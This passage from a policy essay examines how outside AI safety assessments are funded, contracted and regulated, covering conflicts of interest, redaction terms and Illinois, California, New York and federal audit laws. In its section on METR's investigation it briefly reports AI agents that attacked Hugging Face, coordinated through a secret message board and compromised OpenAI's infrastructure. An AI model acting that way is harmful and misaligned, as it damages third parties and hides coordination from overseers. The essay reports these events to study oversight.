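The government could cover losses above the insurer's capital. If it did so for free, the insurer in the example would still save only $5 million from the safeguard. Trout (2024) proposes a mandatory government insurance programme for developers of models trained with more than a set amount of effective compute, which is computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Developers would pay a fee for each training run, preferably based on effective compute, so they would be paying for risks that no private insurer can carry. But if the fee depended only on compute, a careful company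 and a reckless one would pay the same for training runs of the same size. To reward safeguards, the government would have to measure the remaining risk, and would need an assessor the developer had not chosen.

Compulsory insurance is therefore a good way to discipline developers over moderate harms, such as fraud or faulty software, but it cannot replace an independent assessment of catastrophic risks.

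### Who should bear the cost, and who can do the work

Those who create a risk should pay to study it, and some people object to taking payment away from the beneficiary for that reason. Under a levy, the developer still pays but loses control over who receives the money. The objection applies more strongly to studies funded from general taxes, such as the development plans that Ohio requires the public to finance.

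A pooled levy can be unfair, because a developer with simple, well-documented models may subsidise one whose models need months of extra testing. The fund could charge each developer for its own assessments at published rates and use the levy only for shared costs such as training and back-checks. Developers would then pay more if they created more work, but still could not negotiate with the assessor.

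The shortage of competent assessors is a more serious problem. Hadfield writes that the strongest independent work comes from a few small organisations, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which depend on whatever access they can negotiate. Expertise is also slow to build. Jules Kroll, who ran a small rating agency, told the SEC's roundtable that learning to rate a new category of securities took nine to twelve months and could cost millions of dollars. A lottery that included weak firms would sometimes assign one to a dangerous model, and that firm would be likely to miss the danger.

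But the same few firms do the work when developers choose. A fund could assign each task only to assessors qualified for it, so that biologists do not test network attacks, and let firms decline work they cannot do well. Participants at the roundtable suggested paying small agencies to produce unpublished second ratings. The same method would let new AI assessors practise on real models without anyone relying on their results, and the fund could use the better ones as back-checks.

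Koivula and Tlaie point out that some experts have worked at AI companies and hold shares they cannot yet sell. A conflict rule that banned all former employees might leave almost nobody to do the assessments. The fund could instead bar people from assessing a company in which they hold shares or with which they are discussing a job.

The fund could start by assigning only the back-checks, which need eight of the 48 specialists in the budget, and let developers keep choosing their main assessors until enough newcomers have qualified.

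## Writing the terms of an outside AI safety assessment

Even an assessor chosen by a public fund would need a contract with the developer to settle how long the assessor may stay, which staff they may question and what they may publish. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, for work partly inside the company. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. In WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four seemed allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

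There is no accepted standard, but several drafts exist. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group of assessors, has written AEF-1, a 19-page set of minimum conditions with a checklist. The Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, goes further. Brundage and colleagues' proposal for audits covers many of the same topics.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) is more cautious. It describes outside assessments as a complement to the developer's own teams, for use "where appropriate", and its summary mentions methodological independence but not financial independence. This wording suits the Frontier Model Forum's members, who are developers, because it lets them decide when an outsider is appropriate. Assessors would also benefit from the terms in their own documents, which would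 give them access and secure funding. Conrad Stosz chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, works at Transluce and is one of Brundage's co-authors, so these drafts are not entirely separate opinions.

### What financial auditing already requires

Most of the clauses have a precedent in financial auditing, where the client also pays. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts, and Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. The Act and the rules of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) cover nearly all the ties to clients that worry people about AI assessors.

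| Clause | Financial auditing | AI documents |
|---|---|---|
| Fee independent of the finding | SEC rules forbid contingent fees | AI Evaluator Forum letter: no payment or reward that depends on findings |
| Limited reliance on one client | EU rules require a review above 15% of fees | Brundage and colleagues: find alternatives to payment by the developer |
| No shares in the client | SEC rules forbid them for the firm, the audit team and their immediate families | AEF-1: disclose them |
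| No consulting on the work assessed | Sarbanes-Oxley bans a list of services | AI Evaluator Forum letter: no other significant business with the developer |
| Cooling-off period | Sarbanes-Oxley: one year for some moves to the client | Brundage and colleagues: in both directions |
| Access | Sarbanes-Oxley forbids executives to mislead or coerce the auditor | AI Evaluator Forum letter: the same as highly privileged employees |
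| Control of the text | the auditor signs its own opinion | AI Evaluator Forum letter: full editorial control, with limited redactions |
| Protection if the client is displeased | a listed company must report a change of auditor and any recent disagreements | AI Evaluator Forum letter: secure funding and protection from retaliatory lawsuits |

Sarbanes-Oxley also made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring and paying the auditor, so that the executives whose figures are being audited no longer manage the relationship. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter has a weaker rule, which gives assessors the right to speak to the company's board without going through management. A contract for an AI safety assessment could easily include the stronger rule.

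### Fees, shares and other work

OpenAI already promises that its payments do not depend on results. The contract should also set payment dates. If the developer pays only after it has "accepted" the final report, it can withhold the fee until the wording suits it, even if the amount is fixed. Instalments on set dates, with the last due before the developer sees a draft, would prevent this.

Dependence on a single client is harder to limit. American law sets no fixed cap on the share of a firm's income that can come from one client. Under the EU's 2014 audit regulation, a firm that earns more than 15% of its fees from one listed company for three years in a row must discuss the threat to its independence with that company's audit committee. Suppose an assessor's income just covers its costs and it has half a year's costs in savings. Those savings would last one year if it lost a client that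 provides half its income, but more than three years if it lost one that provides 15%, which is long enough to find other work.

AI assessors would struggle to meet such a limit. A firm that gets no more than 15% of its income from any one client needs at least seven clients, and there are hardly seven frontier developers. A strict cap would put most specialist assessors out of business unless they also had income from governments, insurers, donors or a pooled levy. Until such funding exists, it is more realistic to require assessors to publish each client's share of their income.

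The share should include free use of models. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR is funded by donations and takes no pay for its assessments, but AI companies give it access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Credits used for the assessment itself are a working expense, like a desk in the developer's office. Credits for other research are closer to a fee, and the developer can withdraw them at any time. A contract could limit credits to the assessment and require the assessor to publish their value, as METR did with the $400,000 from OpenAI.

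Shares in the developer are a simpler problem, because the assessor can sell them. A researcher with $300,000 of a developer's stock would lose $30,000 if a bad report cut the price by 10%. AEF-1 only requires disclosure, which is weaker than the SEC's ban. It also defines family narrowly, as Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. It covers direct holdings by a spouse, an equivalent partner or a dependant, so an assessor could give the shares to a sister without disclosing them. The SEC defines an auditor's immediate family the same way, but its rules on very large shareholdings and senior financial jobs at the client apply to a wider circle that includes parents and siblings.

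The ban on consulting exists because an auditor who designs a client's accounting system later judges their own work. OpenAI's agreement with Goodfire raises the same concern. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire will analyse models during training to help with debugging and alignment, and that its "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish what it discovers. This may well make the models safer. But if Goodfire helps to correct a model's behaviour and then reports that the behaviour is good, it is partly judging its own work. OpenAI could keep the arrangement, call it engineering support, and have another firm assess the result.

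### How assessors and their advocates get their money

METR refuses fees, which removes one incentive, but donors can have interests too. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 lets an assessor's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The assessor should at least publish the names of its large donors and any such stakes it knows of.

AVERI, the non-profit led by Miles Brundage, promotes audits but does not plan to conduct them. Fortune reported at AVERI's launch in January 2026 that the group had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted. Its funders included Fathom, which promotes licensed private verifiers, and the AI Underwriting Company, which sells insurance and certification for AI systems. Both would benefit if audits became normal, and people from both co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*. AVERI had also accepted donations from current and former employees of frontier AI companies,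 but not from executives. None of this makes the proposals wrong, and readers can judge an argument for cooling-off periods without knowing who paid for it. The funding matters more for claims they cannot check, such as how many competent auditors the market could supply.

The UK's AI Security Institute avoids fees and donations because taxpayers fund it. But it is not a regulator and relies on developers to let it test unreleased models. In a 2024 statement of its approach, it said it would publish only some of its results, withholding proprietary and security-sensitive details, and would not certify any system as safe. The British government also signed partnership agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 that covered economic growth as well as safety, so ministers may prefer not to offend either company.

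### Staff who have worked for the developer, or hope to

AEF-1's checklist has a question about whether anyone on the assessment "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman points to two relationships this leaves out. When METR assessed Anthropic's research in autumn 2026, one team member was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and the checklist answer was still "No". Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then contributed to a METR report that covered OpenAI. His earlier job did not appear in that report's checklist.

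These are conflicts of interest, but Bak-Coleman offers no evidence that either person softened a finding. He found the job talks through METR's disclosures, so METR apparently told its readers more than the checklist required. The checklist still needs another question, because it allows someone negotiating a salary with the developer to truthfully answer "No."

The American accountants' professional code is much stricter, and requires an auditor who is considering a job with a client to tell the firm and leave the audit. AI assessors should adopt the same rule, which would only require them to occasionally replace one team member. A pending offer may be the strongest personal incentive anyone on the team has, since a frontier developer can pay several times what a non-profit can.

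Past employment deserves a milder rule. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, a firm may not audit a company whose chief executive or top finance officer worked on that company's audit for the firm within the previous year. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods in both directions, but they do not give a length in their summary. Former employees know where a developer's weak points are, and some leave over safety concerns, so a long ban could exclude the people most likely to find problems. It would be enough to bar them from assessing their own former projects and require them to disclose the job for some years afterwards. The journal PNAS, which Bak-Coleman cites as a model, asks authors to disclose competing interests from the previous 48 months.

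Ties to a competitor matter as well. AEF-1 bars the developer under assessment from controlling the assessor organisationally or financially, but it does not expressly bar the developer's rivals from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar the work. A rival's influence would probably make the findings harsher, and it would also give OpenAI a legitimate reason to withhold confidential information from the assessor. American heart specialists who write treatment guidelines use a sensible compromise: a panel member with ties to a competing drug company may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations.

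### Disclosure before the work starts: FrontierMath

Disclosure is the easiest clause to include, but the contract for the FrontierMath benchmark forbade it at first. Epoch AI, the research organisation that built the benchmark, published it in November 2024 without naming OpenAI as the funder. In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, explained that the contract had prevented Epoch from revealing the partnership until around the launch of OpenAI's o3 model. He admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems. He also said that Epoch had only a verbal agreement from OpenAI not to train its models on the problems.

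OpenAI may have had an ordinary commercial reason for secrecy, such as hiding its interest in mathematics from rivals. The mathematicians still lost the chance to decide whether they wanted to work for OpenAI, and readers at first judged the benchmark without knowing who had paid for it. A contract should let the assessor name the funder to the public and to contributors from the day of signing.

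The written agreement should also state the limits on the developer's use of the test and withhold part of the test from the developer. Epoch held back a set of about 50 problems. If a model's true score is 25%, a set of that size will usually measure it to within about 12 percentage points. That would expose a grossly inflated score but not a slightly inflated one, so an assessor who expects a dispute needs to hold back more problems.

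### Access and time: METR's August investigation

METR described its terms in unusual detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), its report on the attack on Hugging Face. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, worked at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI set the period to be investigated, and the parties agreed on seven questions. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, or a later episode in which agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure.

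The original plan allowed METR's team two days on site. OpenAI then invited the team back twice, for six days in all, and each visit changed the report. On the first two visits, the team worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. On the third, it received 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the agents' secret message board. The team learned only then that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was the name of an agent and not a stage of a project. That agent had been one of the main organisers, so METR would have misunderstood who was coordinating the work if it had had only the planned two days.

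OpenAI deserves credit for those invitations, since it had no obligation to extend them. But the investigation is a good reason not to rely on the developer's goodwill when writing a contract. The assessor should have a right to more time if the data turn out to be incomplete, and should choose the sample or at least the rule for selecting it. The contract should also let the assessor report any serious problem outside the agreed questions.

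Negotiation cannot remove every limit on an assessment. METR could not question the model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack because OpenAI had shut it down and, by OpenAI's account, cut off its own researchers' access too. The contract can require a developer to preserve a model after an incident, with whatever security the model needs.

The November agreements provide more time, with six people from Apollo Research working inside OpenAI for four months. But OpenAI selects the staff they may interview and may withhold information from them on grounds of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) The assessors can ask to add people to the interview list, but if an employee who is not on it contacts them, they must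 inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an engineer with an embarrassing worry still has no private way to raise it with them.

Developers have good reason to be cautious, because an assessor who has read the training code could take it to a competitor. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) lists ways to prevent this, including company-managed devices, escorts, activity logs and limits on copying. METR and Redwood accepted several of them in a separate pilot at OpenAI that summer. The paper also warns that too much control over an assessor's notes or records could undermine the assessment. The best security measures stop information from leaving the building without affecting the assessor's conclusions.

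### Edits and the right to publish

A developer needs some power to remove secrets from a report. Terms have varied considerably, even within the same company, on what the developer may remove and whether the assessor may tell readers about the removals.

| Assessment | Time | What the developer could remove | What readers could learn about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood, pilot on OpenAI's monitoring | 21 July to 11 August 2026 | sensitive information, from a broad summary of a 61-page report | assessors could not disclose redactions on their own |
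| METR and Redwood, Hugging Face attack | six days, July and August 2026 | any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms | a statement on whether important information was missing |
| METR, research at Anthropic | about 11 weeks to late October 2026 | commercially sensitive details | METR said that some key findings were missing |
| Apollo Research, OpenAI | four months, agreed in November 2026 | confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

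The details of the pilot come from CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, and the details of Apollo's agreement come from Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

The last column matters because it affects whether readers can trust a report that looks clean. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of every 100 assessments find a serious problem and that developers remove the finding from 12 of those reports. Readers then see 92 reports that look clean, but 12 of them (13%) omit a serious problem. If assessors may state that something important is missing, without revealing the finding, readers can treat those 12 with suspicion and rely on the other 80.

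Apollo's terms are the best of the four on paper, because they rule out redacting material merely because it is unfavourable. They are weaker on interviews, since Apollo may not publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may report the refusal. The restriction protects OpenAI from office gossip, but it can also keep out facts that only an employee would mention, which often have no other source.

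METR concluded in its report on Anthropic that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, but the published version left out some of the findings that had most informed METR's view of the risk. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the details would have shown rivals how to go faster, which would have increased the danger.

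That argument is serious, but it is also convenient for a company with commercial secrets. It is hard to say which finding Anthropic would have preferred, because rapid progress alarms safety researchers but attracts investors, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, distinguishes reports that state the facts behind their conclusions from reports that give a public verdict based on private evidence. Readers of the second kind of report have to trust the assessor's judgment as well as their honesty. As a partial remedy, Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted version and giving the full one to the company's board and, in some cases, a regulator. A second assessor with access to the full version could also check whether the withheld evidence supports the verdict.

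Developers can change a report by commenting on drafts as well as by redacting it. After OpenAI commented on the Hugging Face draft, METR made corrections and also edited the draft's structure, emphasis and tone. Brundage and colleagues propose letting developers correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. Correcting errors and influencing conclusions are hardest to separate when a comment concerns emphasis. Emphasis matters because a report's conclusions may not match its results, as happened in some drug trials. The contract could require developers to submit every comment in writing, and let the assessor publish the comments, with any secrets removed, and note which ones led to changes.

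The terms should also set a deadline for the developer's review. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter calls for a time-limited redaction process. If the developer has, say, 30 days to respond and silence counts as consent, it cannot block a report by never finishing its review.

### Retaliation and the three dismissals

The AI Evaluator Forum's letter asks for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues after an unwelcome finding. Both protect the assessor, but an assessment also depends on employees who are willing to talk.

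In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him orally that the reason was how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. He also wrote that "talking to METR was my job". In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni similarly says he was told that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing any intellectual property. The three believe that OpenAI punished them for their work on safety.

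OpenAI says an investigation found clear violations of its policies on sensitive information and a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the three researchers had described. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, it denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising concerns and said it would keep working with outside assessors. It declined to give details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

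The public evidence does not settle who is right. OpenAI's silence is normal for an employer, but it prevents outsiders from testing the accusation. The researchers have given specific accounts, and they have reputations to defend. Balesni's fear that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut off METR has not come true. In November OpenAI signed METR for two further assessments, although it acknowledged that their scope was narrower than METR had proposed.

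The contract with METR could have helped under either account. The three needed a written rule on what METR's contacts could disclose, whether to keep them from sharing too much or to prove that they had done nothing wrong. A good clause would name the contacts, define what they may share, and treat anything within that definition as authorised. The board committee that manages the contract would hear disputes about the boundary before any dismissal. If the developer disciplined anyone over contact with the assessor, it would also have to tell the assessor, who could then consider whether other staff had become afraid to speak.

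Such a clause would not and should not protect an employee who gives the assessor stolen files. It also binds only the company and the assessor, so an employee may need a law to enforce it. Sarbanes-Oxley protects staff of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders, but that is quite different from telling METR that a monitoring system does not work.

### The next invitation

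None of these clauses stops a developer from paying an honest assessor in full and never hiring it again. In a footnote to the Hugging Face report, METR wrote that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that it was aware while drafting that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future. It said these considerations had affected its judgment calls about drafting, editing and redaction, but it stood by its substantive conclusions.

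A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, METR's post about the report on the LessWrong forum, argued that nobody should call such a report independent, because OpenAI could limit METR's future access or not invite it back. That goes too far, since the report contains plenty that was unwelcome to OpenAI, including the number of agents that joined the attack. But METR's own footnote supports the narrower point that the prospect of future access influenced the text, even though METR took no fee.

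Shlegeris writes that Redwood is less dependent on developers, because losing its official relationships with them would be unpleasant but would not threaten its survival. An assessor with other useful work risks less by being blunt, which is an argument for including one on every team.

A fixed term would reduce the pressure on the contract's other clauses. If a developer commits to the same assessor for its next four major models, the assessor cannot lose the second assessment because of a harsh report on the first. The incentive to please the developer returns as the term runs out, and a long relationship can make an assessor too comfortable, so the contract should state from the start that a new assessor will take over when the term ends.

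The other clause comes from the SEC's rules on changing auditors. A listed company that parts with its auditor must disclose this within four business days and describe any disagreements from roughly the past two years, and the former auditor must state in a letter whether it agrees with that description. An AI developer could accept the same duty by contract. It could still drop METR or Apollo after a damaging report, but it would have to announce the decision, and the assessor would have the right to reply. The clause would be of little use against a developer that refuses to sign it or never invites an assessor.

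## Applying American law to AI safety assessments

No American AI law currently requires developers to bring in an outside assessor. Illinois will be the first state to require outside audits, starting in 2028. The main laws and proposals stood as follows in early December 2026.

| Law or proposal | Status | Outside assessment |
|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | enforced since July 2023 | yearly bias audit of hiring software |
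| California's SB 53 | in force since January 2026 | none required, but the developer must report how far it used one |
| New York's RAISE Act | takes effect on 1 January 2027 | as in California |
| Illinois's SB 315 | takes effect on 1 January 2027 | yearly compliance audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Connecticut's pilot | enacted in spring 2026 | voluntary certification |
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | bill introduced in July 2026 | yearly audit, plus continuing assessment of the largest developers |
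| California's SB 813 | failed in 2026 | voluntary certification |
| Dario Amodei's plan | published in November 2026 | compulsory outside testing |

### Illinois: a yearly audit of the developer's own rules

The Illinois Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5, and the House passed it by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

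"Large frontier developers" must hire and pay an outside auditor every year. These are companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations and whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million. Some other duties, such as filing a disclosure statement and protecting whistleblowers, begin a year before the audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

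The first audit reports may not appear until 2029. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. The duty to have a safety framework also begins on 1 January 2028, so there will be no record of compliance to audit on that day.

A framework is the developer's written account of how it manages catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident of certain kinds will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The auditor checks whether the developer published and followed a framework, reported on each new model, and avoided materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

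This is an audit of the company and doesn't require anyone to test a model. The AI developer also chooses the thresholds in its own framework, whereas Norwood's code, though too vague, was at least not written by the developer there. Suppose an AI developer promises extra safeguards only if a model raises beginners' success at a dangerous task by 50 percentage points. A model that raises it from 10% to 45% would need no extra safeguards, and the auditor would have to report that the developer had complied.

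The ban on false statements could lead an auditor to investigate further. If a developer claims that its model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, the auditor has a reason to ask for the evidence. But the Act excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so an auditor who wants to finish quickly can stop after finding that the developer had some basis for the claim.

### What counts as a financial interest

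A developer may not hire an auditor if either "has a financial interest in the other party". The Act does not define the phrase, and no court has interpreted it.

The audit fee cannot count as a forbidden financial interest, because the next sentence of the Act allows the developer to pay the auditor, provided that neither the payment nor its amount depends on the results. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, a law firm's summary, likewise describes the ban as covering any financial interest other than payment for the service.

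An auditor's hope for repeat business almost certainly doesn't count as an interest in the company either, because the interest is in next year's contract. The Act requires an audit every year but never requires a new auditor, so the legislature evidently expected some auditors to return. Explicitly offering next year's audit in exchange for a clean report would probably be illegal, because it makes a payment depend on the results, but few developers would need to make the offer explicit. In the earlier model of the false report, the Act changes neither the value of future work nor the auditor's chance of getting it.

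Free computing credits are the hardest case. The Act allows credits for the audit itself, because they are at most payment in kind, but credits for the auditor's other research are more doubtful. If "financial interest" means something like shares or a loan, credits the auditor has already spent would not count, but an unspent balance might, because it resembles a debt the developer owes the auditor. Under McDermott's broader wording, any benefit other than payment for the audit could disqualify the auditor, including spent credits and perhaps a separate consulting contract. A court could reasonably choose either reading, so a careful developer would end such gifts before hiring the auditor.

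The bar also covers a developer's stake in its auditor. If Anthropic still holds its stake in Goodfire, Goodfire cannot audit Anthropic. Goodfire could still audit OpenAI, because the Act has no rule on stakes held by the developer's rivals.

The rule is surprisingly lenient towards individuals because it applies to the auditor as an organisation. The report only has to name the people who worked on the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest. A firm could apparently assign someone who owns shares in the developer to the audit, which the SEC forbids in a financial audit. Yet the Act sets no minimum amount for the firm's own interests. Read literally, it could disqualify a large accounting firm for owning a few shares in a listed developer such as Meta.

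The requirement that auditors follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" might fill some of these gaps. In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" is the name of a body of rules that require the auditor to be independent of the client. If a court gave the phrase the same meaning here, the accountants' rules on shareholdings and job offers might apply to AI auditors too. But the legislature may have meant only whatever standards AI auditors come to accept, and so far they have several competing drafts.

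### What Illinois will publish and punish

The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls and describe the audit's methods. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General.

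The developer redacts the report. It may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why. The Act entitles officials only to the redacted version. The developer must keep the full report while the model is in use and for five years afterwards, so the Attorney General could probably obtain it in a lawsuit. But officials would first need grounds to sue, and the evidence for those grounds might be redacted.

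Auditors have a right to all materials reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer may require them to read the material on its premises and may restrict note-taking, which would make it hard for an auditor to defend a disputed finding months later. The law firm Cooley warns developers that audit reports could become roadmaps for regulators, and suggests reviewing the role of legal privilege, the right to keep communications with lawyers secret. A developer that ran its internal safety reviews through its lawyers might try to use privilege to withhold those reviews from the auditor.

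Under the bill as passed by the Illinois General Assembly, a developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the Attorney General can sue. In the earlier budget, the staff and computing for a full model assessment cost about $2 million. A compliance audit may well cost less. If it cost as much, a developer could save about $1 million by skipping the first one and paying the maximum penalty, and bad publicity would deter it more than the penalty.

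The Act sets no penalty for an auditor who signs a false report, creates no licence that the state could revoke, and doesn't provide for back-checks. An auditor found to have misled the public would risk its reputation and perhaps an ordinary lawsuit.

### California and New York: disclosing who was involved

California's legislature considered compulsory audits before Illinois did. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes a draft of SB 53 that required annual audits from 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The final law left out this requirement. Illinois's audit requirement starts in 2028, two years earlier than the one in the California draft.

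California's SB 53 requires disclosure instead. A large frontier developer must publish a framework describing its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risk, according to the copy of the law in AGORA, a database of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). For each new model, it must also summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A developer that used no evaluators can comply by saying so. If it did use them, it doesn't have to report who paid them, how it chose them or what it let them see.

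Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that, without a strong requirement for outside verification, California may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. The group campaigns for AI regulation, but its argument is sound for violations that leave no public trace. For example, if a developer describes a test that it never ran, the state will probably find out only from an employee.

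One provision of SB 53 could apply to conflicts of interest. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, with the same good-faith exception as in Illinois. A developer that calls an assessment "independent" when the assessor owns its shares may be making such a statement, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A developer can avoid this risk by not describing its assessors as independent.

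New York's RAISE Act repeats California's wording on evaluators. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) reports that lawmakers replaced much of the original text with that of California's similar law. The RAISE Act's maximum penalties are the same as those in Illinois.

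New York also has a new regulator, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). The final text of the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lets the office consider additional requirements for reporting or publishing information. The office could probably use this power to make developers state who selected and paid each evaluator, which would take a few sentences per model. Requiring an audit would be a much bigger step, and a court might well decide that it needs a new law.

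New York and Illinois both charge large developers a share of the cost of administering their laws. This is a small compulsory levy of the kind discussed earlier, although it pays for officials rather than assessors. Either legislature could fund back-checks just by widening the purpose of the charge.

The governor has also launched a research centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review developers' frameworks. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the centre has $55 million in donations and capital. It should publish its donors' names, for the same reason METR should. The RAISE Act doesn't require developers to give the centre access to unreleased models, so it may have to negotiate for access, as other evaluators do. Enforcement looks more serious, since New York's Attorney General announced a dedicated AI unit on 17 November, according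 to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

### An earlier test: New York City's hiring law

Since 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required an "independent auditor" to test for bias in the automated tools that employers and employment agencies use to screen candidates for jobs or promotion. The auditor must have compared, within the past year, how often the tool selects or gives high scores to people of each sex and ethnic group. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The employer or the software's vendor normally pays for the audit.

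The city's definition of independence is better than the one in Illinois. An auditor has to be capable of "objective and impartial judgment". The rules disqualify anyone who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, anyone who works for the employer or vendor during the audit, and anyone with a direct or "material indirect" financial interest in either company. Because an indirect interest has to be material, a firm is not disqualified over a trivial holding in an investment fund. The ban on people who worked on the tool covers much of the consulting that Illinois leaves unclear. Neither the city nor Illinois has dealt with repeat business.

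For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had students search the websites of 391 employers. The students found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Many of the other employers may not have broken the law, because the rule applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment. In practice, employers decide for themselves whether their tool does, so an employer that expects an embarrassing audit has a reason to decide that the rule doesn't apply.

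*Enforcement of Local Law 144*, a December 2025 review by the New York State Comptroller, found that the responsible city department had relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. The department had also checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases, which suggests that the department had either missed most of the problems or interpreted the law very generously. Fines start at no more than $500 and rise to $1,500 for repeated violations, so even employers who were caught had little to fear.

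The independence clause was the best part of Local Law 144, but it made little difference because most employers never hired an auditor. The state laws on frontier AI should do better on coverage. A developer can less easily dispute its revenue or computing power than an employer can dispute the role of a hiring tool, and with only a handful of large developers, a missing report will be obvious. The quality of the reports will be harder to police. If a state relies on complaints to find weak AI safety audits, it may receive as few as the city did.

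### The FRONTIER Act: two kinds of assessor

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026, with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, among the five original cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In mid-September the bill was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI bill could be ready for a vote in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

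The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create a compliance audit much like the one in Illinois and add a more demanding assessment for the biggest companies.

| | Compliance audit | IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Who must have one | developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
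| What the assessor asks | did the developer follow its framework? | are the framework and the developer's practices good enough? |
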